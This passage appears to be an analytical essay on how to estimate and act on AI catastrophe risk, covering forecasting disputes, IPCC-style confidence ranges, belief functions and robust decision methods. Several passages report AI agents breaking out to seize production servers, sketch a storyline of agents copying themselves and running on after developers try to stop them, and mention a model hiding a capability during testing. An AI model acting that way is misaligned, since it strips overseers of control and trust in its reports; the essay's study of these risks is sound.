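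An imprecise probability is more dangerous when the stakes are very large. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he estimates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, but if it means a thousandth of an existing 1% risk, the figure is about 80,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that God exists. The comparison suits tiny probabilities but not a probability of 1%, which people would take seriously if it were the chance of a nuclear accident.

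Dropping the numbers would also make disagreements harder to see. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show how differently people interpret the same number, and say they would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But they could see how far apart they were only because Khan had given a number, and they replied with one of their own, roughly 0.015%. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, could mean 1% or 30%.

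### Justifying restrictions to people who disagree

The political part of the argument doesn't depend on whether the numbers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open releases of AI models disadvantages the companies and users who would benefit from those releases. It therefore owes them an explanation, and a guess that nobody can explain would not meet this standard even if it were correct.

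Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in 2025 in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They add that policies that restrict freedom, such as requiring a license to develop certain models, need more justification than policies that do not, such as funding defenses against AI risks. They also doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of an illegitimate restriction for a cost-benefit calculation.

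Narayanan and Kapoor are right that officials owe people reasons. But inaction can also rest on a belief that reasonable people reject. If a company builds a system that one of its own senior researchers thinks could kill everyone, the people exposed to that risk never agreed to it and can reasonably deny that it is negligible. To choose between developers and bystanders, Narayanan and Kapoor must also assume that restricting developers requires more justification than leaving bystanders exposed to a speculative risk. Many people would accept this, but it is a moral claim and doesn't follow from anything about forecasting.

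*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, proposes a more flexible version of the 2024 rule. The more "extraordinary" a measure is, the stronger the justification it needs. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Voluntary testing before release ranks fairly low on this scale. Precaution can be warranted under this version, which makes it easier to apply than the 2024 rule, since reasonable people object to almost every safety regulation.

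### Doubts about low estimates

The 2024 essay calls the risk impossible to estimate, then concludes that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Several commenters replied that the lack of a valid method undermines an estimate of "negligible" as much as an estimate of 10%. One commenter borrowed the example of reliable but vague news that aliens will arrive in 20 years. People would have no reference class or theory for estimating the danger, but hardly anyone would take that as a reason not to prepare.

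Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they look only for reasons why estimates might be too high, because advocates use high estimates to justify limiting freedom and so carry the burden of proof. That is a sensible way to assign the burden, but a failure to prove that AI is dangerous is not evidence that it is safe.

Their claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs its own support. The 2025 essay argues that if only a few companies have powerful AI, their mistakes become single points of failure and fewer outsiders can do safety research. But it also accepts that restrictions might help contain a superintelligence, so whether they raise or lower the risk depends on which view of AI is correct.

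One of their reasons to expect inflated estimates is also weak. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero probability to an event that happens, so they think a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the high end. But the score rewards reporting the average of the range, as they explain in another footnote. A forecaster who considers 1% and one in a million equally plausible should therefore report about 0.5%, not 1%. Their concern about selection bias is better founded, since people who already believe that AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it.

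The same standard applies to other reassuring claims. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The short deadline makes this much easier to defend than a similar claim about 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that "normal" does not mean predictable. But in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". That is also a forecast, and skeptics could fairly ask for its reference class.

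### Accountability

An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus made a related reply: people who call a risk negligible are already forecasting, only in words that nobody can check. Suppose one person puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Another puts extinction at 10% and the attack at 80%. If the attack happens, both may become more worried, but only up to a limit:

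P(extinction, given the attack) ≤ P(extinction) / P(attack)

The first person's probability can rise to at most 1 in 10,000, and the second's to at most 12.5%. In the employee's version, the first person moves to 1 in 1,000, which contradicts the earlier figures. The error somewhat supports the employee's point, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had used words instead of numbers.

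The employee wants to add probabilities to scenarios, not replace them. A scenario describes how a disaster could unfold, and probabilities for its early steps show what each person expects to see first. Others can then hold people accountable for their forecasts of cyberattacks and technical progress, though not for the extinction figure. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such near-term forecasts are useful, so the two sides disagree less than their essays' titles suggest.

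### What the critics would publish

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the evidence and process behind every forecast, and to concentrate on milestones that are both measurable and important. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams. They would prefer forecasts about labor markets or military spending on AI.

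Kapoor has since helped write such forecasts with the team that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, who are much more worried about AI than he is. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that AI will saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Events can prove this wrong within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help whether the risk is large or small, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection.

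A report in this style could begin its discussion of loss of control with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The report could then explain how the agents got out and name a more alarming milestone, such as agents keeping their access after the developer tries to remove it. A regulator could do more with this account than with a probability of 10%, though it still wouldn't show whether a $10 billion precaution is worth the money.

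Incidents like this also weaken one premise of the 2024 argument. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models, too, hacked real systems during testing. Forecasters therefore have the beginnings of a reference class for AI agents escaping their restrictions, which they lacked in 2024, but they still have none for the later steps in which an escape becomes a global catastrophe.

Forecasters are no closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts Amodei's 25% with expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks in near real time. The institute says the best models are now almost as accurate as superforecasters. Using models makes forecasts cheaper and faster to update, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because a model's accuracy on ordinary questions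 may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

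## The case for reporting ignorance separately from probability

A single probability of AI catastrophe doesn't show how much its author knows. The IPCC's confidence ratings do, but only in words, so a minister can't use them in a calculation. Two other proposals express ignorance in numbers. One replaces the single probability with a range, which widens as the reader demands more confidence. In the other, experts state how much of the evidence supports an outcome, how much counts against it, and how much they don't know.

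### A conflict between two climate findings

The idea of using ranges came from a puzzle in the IPCC's 2013 findings on climate sensitivity. The IPCC had high confidence that it was likely (at least 66%) to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely (at most 10%) to exceed 6°C. This seems reasonable, since scientists often know more about moderate values than about extreme ones.

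Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, showed that the findings conflict. If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, at most about a third remains for all other values, including those above 6°C. High confidence in the first claim should therefore imply high confidence that a value above 6°C is "unlikely" (0 to 33%). Yet the report seemed to allow no more than medium confidence in any statement about such values.

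The IPCC's procedure makes this hard to avoid, because authors decide how confident they are before they assign a likelihood, so each outcome gets one level of confidence. They could avoid it by giving every part of the temperature range the same confidence rating, but that would hide real differences in the evidence. They could also declare that a rating doesn't apply to anything readers infer from a finding, but then nobody could use the ratings in calculations.

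Helgeson and colleagues propose that confidence should apply to a probability range instead of an outcome. Assessors could then put the probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 6°C at 0 to 10% with medium confidence and at 0 to 33% with high confidence. These statements are consistent because a wider range is easier to support, just as someone guessing a stranger's age can be surer of "between 20 and 70" than of "between 40 and 45". The confidence rating also shows how strong the evidence is, which the range alone doesn't. The IPCC gave the same likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, although the evidence for it had grown.

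### Building the ranges

A probability distribution for climate sensitivity assigns a probability to every range of values. The distributions judged most plausible form a small set, and adding less plausible ones produces successively larger sets. Each larger set corresponds to a higher level of confidence. The range for an outcome runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. Adding distributions can widen this range but never narrow it.

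Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, illustrate this with made-up distributions. The smallest set, for medium confidence, contains two distributions, one giving almost no chance of exceeding 6°C and the other just under 10%, so the range is 0 to 10%. For high confidence they add three more, the most pessimistic of which gives 20%, so the range widens to 0 to 20%. That is still narrower than the 0 to 33% that follows from the published findings, so authors who had such a set could tell readers more by printing both ranges. Bradley and colleagues found no case of the IPCC doing this.

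People can also carry ranges through a calculation, which they cannot do with ratings of "high confidence" alone. Suppose analysts have high confidence in three invented ranges: a 50 to 90% chance that AI systems acquire some dangerous capability, a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses it if they do, and a 1 to 20% chance that serious harm follows. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.005% and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8%, and the analysts can report that range with high confidence too.

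A panel might publish something like the following about the risk of a global catastrophe this century from loss of control over AI. These numbers are also invented.

| Confidence | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% |
| Medium | 0–33% |
| High | 0–100% |

This shows how far the estimate might move, which neither an intelligence analyst's "low confidence" nor the IPCC's "limited evidence, low agreement" does.

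The last row rules nothing out, since every probability is between 0 and 100%. Bradley and colleagues accept that such a range looks uninformative, but they think policymakers may sometimes want to know how little scientists can say at the highest confidence level. That seems right for AI, because the row would stop a company from claiming high confidence that the risk is negligible, or an activist from claiming high confidence that it is large.

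Ranges are easier to justify for AI systems that people can test. Wilson and colleagues suggest that evaluators report a range, such as a 25 to 50% chance that a model produces inaccurate information, and rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. But they found that only one of 21 common measures of fairness in hiring tools could express uncertainty as a probability.

### Higher stakes, higher confidence

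A decision-maker with several probability ranges has to choose one. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the more someone stands to lose, the more confidence a probability judgment needs before it can influence the decision.

Hill imagines a governor who can bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. Advisers who haven't counted the balls estimate that at most ten are red. The governor wins $10,000 if the ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If the advisers are right, the bet is worth at least $9,990 on average, so the governor accepts.

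If both sums were 1,000 times larger, the governor could win $10 million or lose $1 billion. In standard decision theory this shouldn't change the choice, because the gains and losses have grown in proportion. But with $1 billion at stake, the governor may not want to rely on the advisers' estimate. A governor who relies only on what is certain has to allow for as many as 10,000 red balls, which would mean a 1% chance of losing. In that worst case the bet loses $100,000 on average, so the governor declines it.

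In the version of the rule that Hill studies most closely, the value of an option is:

value = lowest expected value under any distribution in the set that the stakes require

The stakes are the worst outcome the option could lead to. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient" then sets how much confidence those stakes require, and people can reasonably choose different coefficients. Bradley and colleagues like that scientists supply the ranges while officials decide how cautious to be. Authors who publish only one range partly make that decision for their readers. The rule also needs only a ranking of confidence levels, which is all the IPCC provides, whereas several rival rules need a numerical weight for each distribution.

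Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The measure is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 20%. With the invented ranges, a minister who requires only low confidence uses a worst case of 10% and rejects it. One who requires medium confidence uses 33% and accepts it. The earlier $10 billion measure, which breaks even at 0.2%, passes at every confidence level.

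If the minister requires high confidence, the worst case is a 100% chance of disaster, and the rule implies that the minister should pay up to $5 trillion to halve the risk. This is a serious problem for AI, because a global catastrophe has about the highest stakes possible and so requires the most confidence. Hill's rule works better where there are data. In another of his examples, the chance that a reactor component fails under extreme conditions has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.05% and a 99% interval of 0.005 to 0.065%, so demanding more confidence raises the worst case only slightly.

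The rule may also fail to favor either option. A ban on advanced AI might itself cause a catastrophe, for instance if a reckless government ignored it and built the technology first. If nobody can put a confident limit on that risk either, both options have the same worst case. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, treats preferences as indeterminate when confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. This is honest, but it gives no guidance to a minister who still has to choose.

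Officials could replace the worst case with an average of the worst and best cases. For a range of 0 to 100%, weighting the two equally gives the same result as assuming a probability of 50%, which no evidence supports. *Knightian uncertainty*, a blog post, rejects the worst-case rule and defends the standard use of a single probability for each outcome. The philosopher John Broome likewise advises climate policymakers to keep calculating expected values and do their best with the probabilities. Bradley and colleagues reply that policymakers may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on guesses made only because the theory requires precise numbers.

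Requiring high confidence doesn't always lead to caution. In *Responses to Community Comments*, climate scientists discussing sea-level rise object to including processes that are too poorly understood for robust projections. Like Hill, they want decisions to rest on well-supported claims. But they would leave out an alarming possibility until the evidence improves, while Hill's governor leaves out a reassuring estimate. A government that promises to act only on high-confidence findings about AI should therefore also say what it will assume until it has such findings.

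### Where the distributions come from

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, questions what the distributions in the sets represent. They can't be competing estimates of a physical chance, since the published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly reflect ignorance, not randomness. They could be the degrees of belief that all the evidence permits, but scientists have rarely worked these out even for climate sensitivity, and there is no principled way to rank them by plausibility. If authors sorted the published distributions instead, the resulting ranges would be arbitrary, because most of these distributions reflect only part of the evidence and no one holds them as an overall view.

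Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that they never committed to one procedure for producing the ratings, and that IPCC authors used a version of the disputed procedure in the Sixth Assessment. They also defend accepting a wider range in exchange for more confidence, and attribute the opposition to an overzealous Bayesianism that doesn't suit the IPCC.

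Partial evidence is less of a problem for AI, because forecasters usually give an overall view. The ranking is a bigger problem. A team could put the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% in its smallest set and report 0.1 to 25% with low confidence. But it is unclear what the team should add for medium confidence, since the 33% in the invented example is no better justified than 40% would be. Two teams could also mean different things by "medium". Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a common scale for confidence, comparable to the standard meter in Paris, and nobody has developed one.

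### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, traces evidence theory to work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976, and lists applications in medicine, finance and climate change. Lohn proposed using it for AI risk in May 2026 and had not yet seen anyone try.

In ordinary probability, an 80% chance that a suspect is guilty means a 20% chance of innocence. Lohn describes a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. If the witness is reliable, Mustard is guilty, and if not, the accusation isn't evidence of either guilt or innocence. The jury therefore has 80% support for guilt and none for innocence, and the remaining 20% is ignorance.

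Lohn writes such a judgment as a triplet, [for, against, unknown], whose parts add up to 1. The jury's triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], and the triplet for the die with three hidden faces is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against, or 1 minus the second number. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, the third number.

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn ignores the unknown part:

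probability = for / (for + against)

A single probability can therefore come from very different states of knowledge. The first two triplets in the table below both give the concerned group's 25%. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and considers catastrophe fairly unlikely, while one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. Lohn includes the last triplet because some people may say "25% probability" when they mean a Belief of 25%.

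| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The last column depends on an assumption about how the missing evidence would divide. Lohn's formula divides it in the same proportions as the known evidence. An analyst could just as well split it evenly, which would give the expert who knows almost nothing a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. Lohn's footnote compares ignorance to a starting probability of 0.5, which seems to fit the even split better. The formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against an outcome. For example, it converts a triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] to a probability of 100%, even though there is almost no evidence for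 the outcome.

The choice of conversion affects what a low estimate implies. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, despite their 250-fold disagreement. The skeptics' triplet would be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. By Lohn's formula, these give 0.1% and 25%. If ignorance is split evenly, the skeptics' triplet gives about 25%, and nobody can reach 0.1% without claiming to know at least 99.8% of what matters. (Lohn presents the shared Belief as a mathematical possibility and thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differ.)

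Lohn's advice avoids the conversion by having policymakers ask two extra questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst then multiplies:

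- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the 0.29 of conflict between experts as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], which makes sense if the experts disagree because they know too little. Dempster's rule treats the conflict as uninformative, so it discards the 0.29 and divides the other numbers by 0.71 to make them add up to 1 again, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

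Lohn also works through two other readings of the same experts. In one, the remainder is pure ignorance. In the other, it is evidence against catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance.

| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
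| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32% for two experts who nearly agreed. It depends more on how the remainder is read than on which rule is chosen, and we can't tell which reading is right from a survey that asks only for a probability.

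Combining estimates of 15 and 20% into 4.2% is correct if the experts have separate evidence, just as two independent negative medical tests are more reassuring than one. Dempster's rule assumes this independence, as Cattaneo stresses in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, which suggests an alternative for cases where it is doubtful. Independence is usually doubtful among AI experts because they read many of the same papers. For experts who have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their individual figures of 4.5 and 6%.

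Using Dempster's rule to combine a whole panel's estimates could be seriously misleading. If ten experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the combined Belief in catastrophe would be about one in a million if the analyst treated the remaining 80% as evidence against catastrophe, but 89% if the analyst treated it as ignorance.

Yager's rule has a different flaw. Its results depend on the order in which the experts are combined. Suppose a third expert, C, has the triplet [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Combining A with B and then adding C gives a Belief of 16%, but combining A with C and then adding B gives 11.5%.

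### Paradoxes and other criticisms

Lohn concedes that the rules can produce paradoxes and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a version of Zadeh's best-known example adapted to AI, one expert is 99% certain that AI progress will stall and 1% certain of catastrophe. Another is 99% certain that AI will transform the economy safely and 1% certain of catastrophe. Each rules out the outcome that the other considers almost certain. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both support, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and makes it 100% certain, although both experts considered it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.01% and leaves 99.99% unknown, which is much more sensible but gives a minister almost no information.

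Judea Pearl argues in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that belief function theory has trouble representing incomplete knowledge, especially if-then statements. The usual ways of encoding these statements lead to counterintuitive conclusions when people chain them together or reason case by case. This is a serious weakness for AI risk, where many arguments, like Carlsmith's, are chains of conditional steps. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl says that extensive experiments and theoretical work are needed before anyone can apply the theory safely.

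In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a message to other researchers, Pearl (1999) interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, rather than the probability that the claim is true. For the partly hidden die, the Belief of 1/6 is the chance of landing on the face known to have a star. This interpretation makes a low Belief in AI catastrophe much less reassuring, because an outcome can be probable even when hardly anyone could prove it in advance.

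A high Plausibility is also weak grounds for alarm. It can be close to 100% for any disaster that nobody has studied, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn thinks large Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but officials who reacted to Plausibility alone would have to prepare for many dangers that no evidence supports.

Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". Experts may be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities because they have had less practice, or better if judging a source's reliability is easier than judging its claim. Lohn uses them mainly because they describe risk more clearly, not because they are more accurate.

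### What each method asks and offers

Experts can answer Lohn's two questions more easily than they can give probability ranges at several levels of confidence, but it isn't clear what the answers measure. The evidence about AI catastrophe has no known total, unlike the faces of a die, so an expert who reports 99.6% ignorance is guessing that total. A probability range at least has a familiar unit, and when experts give ranges for more ordinary questions, people can check them against events.

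Ranges are also more useful to decision-makers, who can compare them directly with a measure's break-even probability, as in the $1 trillion example. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the minister considering the $10 billion measure would find a Belief of 0.1%, below the break-even point of 0.2%, and a Plausibility of 99.7%, far above it. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility can't always be treated as the lowest and highest possible probabilities when the evidence comes from conflicting experts.

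Triplets are better at showing why people disagree. If two groups agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but disagree on the evidence against it, they should discuss the evidence against it. If both report mostly ignorance, research is likely to help them more than further debate. A panel could therefore ask Lohn's questions first and use the answers to decide how quickly its probability ranges should widen. It would still have to explain to the minister why 0 to 100% was the only range it could give with high confidence.

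## The case for choosing policies without probabilities

A minister whose advisers can give only a 0 to 100% range with high confidence could instead ask which policy would turn out acceptably whoever is right. The skeptics and the concerned group may never agree on a probability, but they might agree on a policy that neither would greatly regret. Analysts have several methods based on this idea, which they use to look for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures rather than the best policy for the most likely one.

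Planning around a single forecast can go badly wrong. The Channel Tunnel between England and France opened in 1994. Most forecasts of its passenger numbers had left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and twenty years later traffic still had not reached the predicted level. Planners could have seen how cheap flights would affect the tunnel's revenue without knowing how likely those flights were.

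### What makes uncertainty deep

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls uncertainty deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the main forces at work affect one another, how probable the possible values of key variables are, or how good or bad each outcome would be. AI catastrophe meets all three conditions, since the skeptics and the concerned group disagree about both theory and probability, and developers and bystanders may weigh the same outcome differently.

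Specialists commonly rank uncertainty in four levels, between complete certainty and total ignorance.

| Level | What people know | Everyday example | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough to plan on one forecast | When the mail will arrive | Use the forecast and check small variations |
| 2 | The probabilities of the possible outcomes | Which supermarket line will move fastest | Compare expected results |
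| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether it will rain, with no forecast to consult | Keep an umbrella in the car |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, with disputed models or values | Which career will suit a teenager for life | Test plans widely and adjust them |
| 4b | Only that they don't know | An event nobody has imagined | Stay flexible |

Deep uncertainty is level 4. Loss of control over AI belongs there, though cyber intrusions are closer to level 2.

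### Testing policies against many futures

The best-known method for level 4 is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. Analysts first work with the people involved to list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures by which they would judge success, and the relationships among these. A computer then runs each policy through hundreds to millions of futures, each with different assumptions. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, revise the policy to deal with them, and run it again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of starting from a best-estimate future.

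In an early application, RAND researchers compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each energy technology, how quickly news of a good technology spreads, and how much damage warming does. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and excluded any in which a technology spread faster than the fastest on record. A search for the most varied combinations produced 1,611 futures. Although all of them fit the same history, their mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax and subsidies together performed close to the best available policy across a wide range of these futures.

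If a policy fails in 300 of the 1,611 futures, a list of those 300 is no use to a minister. Analysts therefore use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common. The result is a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes, such as "clean technology stays expensive and warming does more damage than expected". The minister then knows what the policy depends on and what to watch for.

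Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century and found that no policy fixed in advance was robust. They then tested policies that set an environmental milestone and adjust the effort to meet it, and settled on one named Safety Valve, which relaxes the milestone if meeting it becomes too expensive. They also described the futures in which Safety Valve still did badly, something advisers who recommend a single best policy don't usually do.

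### When nobody trusts the simulation

Robust decision making works without a forecast, but it still requires running a simulation, which is a problem when no model of the outcome has a track record.

Long before AI, RAND's analysts argued about whether models are useful when their predictions can't be trusted. In April 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set out on a voyage of about two months to retake them. Both sides' forces were known, so skeptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who built its combat simulations to predict the war. The modelers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

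Supporters of robust decision making answer that British commanders mainly needed to decide which forces to bring and how to use them. A model that can't predict a war might still show that one choice goes wrong much more easily than another. This is convincing when the model contains the mechanisms that could defeat a policy. The climate researchers had 50 years of data to keep their futures realistic, but a simulation of AI catastrophe would have no such data. Running it a million times with different numbers wouldn't change its structure, so the failure that matters most might never appear.

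Info-gap analysis has the same weakness in a sharper form. The method grew out of work on mechanical reliability. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, its central question is how far the data and models can err before a choice stops giving an adequate result:

robustness = the largest error in the estimate for which even the worst result is still acceptable

Suppose a developer estimates that filter A blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and needs it to block at least 90%. Filter B blocks an estimated 93%, but it needs to block only 80% because a second safeguard checks the requests it lets through. The estimate for A can be 5 percentage points too high and A will still meet its requirement. The estimate for B can be 13 points too high, so B is the more robust choice.

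*Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a critic's website, objects that this robustness is local, because the analyst measures it outward from the starting estimate. If filter B really blocks only 40% of requests, its 13-point margin is worthless. The website also argues that the method is a familiar worst-case rule under another name. The first objection is manageable for a filter that people can test, but for AI catastrophe there is no estimate good enough to start from.

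Other methods need no simulation at all:

| Method | What it requires | Usable without a simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | A simulation that can run under many assumptions | No |
| Info-gap analysis | A model and a best estimate | No |
| Assumption-based planning | A written plan | Yes |
| Adaptive plans with warning signs | Signs people can observe, and responses prepared in advance | Yes |
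| Storylines | A consistent account of causes and effects | Yes |
| Lists of outcomes not ruled out | A reason why each outcome could happen | Yes |

People using the last four methods still reason from assumptions about how the world works, but they don't have to turn those assumptions into equations. This makes the methods easier to apply to AI, but it also makes mistaken assumptions harder to find.

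### Plans with warning signs

RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners mark the assumptions in a written plan that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then ask which of these could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they look for ways to make the failure less likely, ways to limit the damage, and signs that it has begun.

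This approach is well suited to AI developers' safety arguments. Anthropic, for example, based its rating for biological weapons on the assumption that its filters were running, but they were off in conversations with contractors. Without estimating the probability of an attack, a planner who had identified this assumption could have arranged an independent check that the filters were on, restricted what contractors could ask, and sent occasional test requests that a working filter should block.

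An adaptive plan also specifies in advance what people will do when a sign appears. If-then commitments apply this idea to AI. If a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds work roughly this way. Skeptics can accept such a commitment because developers have to do little if the capability never appears, and worried people can accept it because it applies before any disaster.

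The plan works only if the warning sign comes early enough. Suppose a government needs 18 months to respond to it. According to the United Nations panel's figures, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, AI could complete tasks 6 to 23 times longer by the time the government responded. Rules written for the system that triggered the warning could be out of date when they took effect, so the government should draft rules beforehand and design them for much more capable systems.

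A commitment also works only if the company can't redefine its thresholds as results come in, and it would fail altogether if a model hid a capability during testing.

### Storylines and outcomes nobody can rule out

A storyline is a physically or causally consistent account of how an outcome could happen, without a probability attached. Climate scientists use storylines partly because people find an event easier to picture than a distribution. Planners can also use them to work backward from an outcome they couldn't cope with. For example, the manager of a flood barrier can start from the water level that would top it and ask what would have to happen to the ice sheets for the water to get that high.

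The IPCC's Sixth Assessment projected a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 meter by 2100 under very high emissions, but did not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters, because scientists don't understand some ice-sheet processes well. According to the assessment, the higher rise could happen if the floating ice shelves that hold back Antarctic glaciers break up early, the exposed ice retreats rapidly or collapses at its cliffs, and Greenland melts faster than projected. This improved on the 2007 assessment, which had left rapid ice flow out of its projections. A city could build its levee for 1 meter of rise, make the foundations strong enough for 2, and monitor the ice shelves.

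The guidance behind this approach, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences and doesn't require a number. If authors can't quantify the probability, they should describe the potential in another way that helps people decide whether to take it seriously and how it compares with the dangers of acting differently.

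That last condition matters because almost anything could go wrong. Reisinger and colleagues point out that leaving the house can always lead to harm, but nobody would describe it as a risk that needs managing on a normal day, though people might during a pandemic. Anyone who lists possible AI disasters therefore needs to explain why each one is more credible than the endless others that nobody can rule out.

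A storyline about loss of control could start from the break-in at Hugging Face and continue with agents copying themselves to computers the developer doesn't control, obtaining money, and operating after the developer tries to stop them. These steps are increasingly speculative, but a reader can see which ones a safeguard could block. The danger is that each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told.

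### Scenarios that readers took for forecasts

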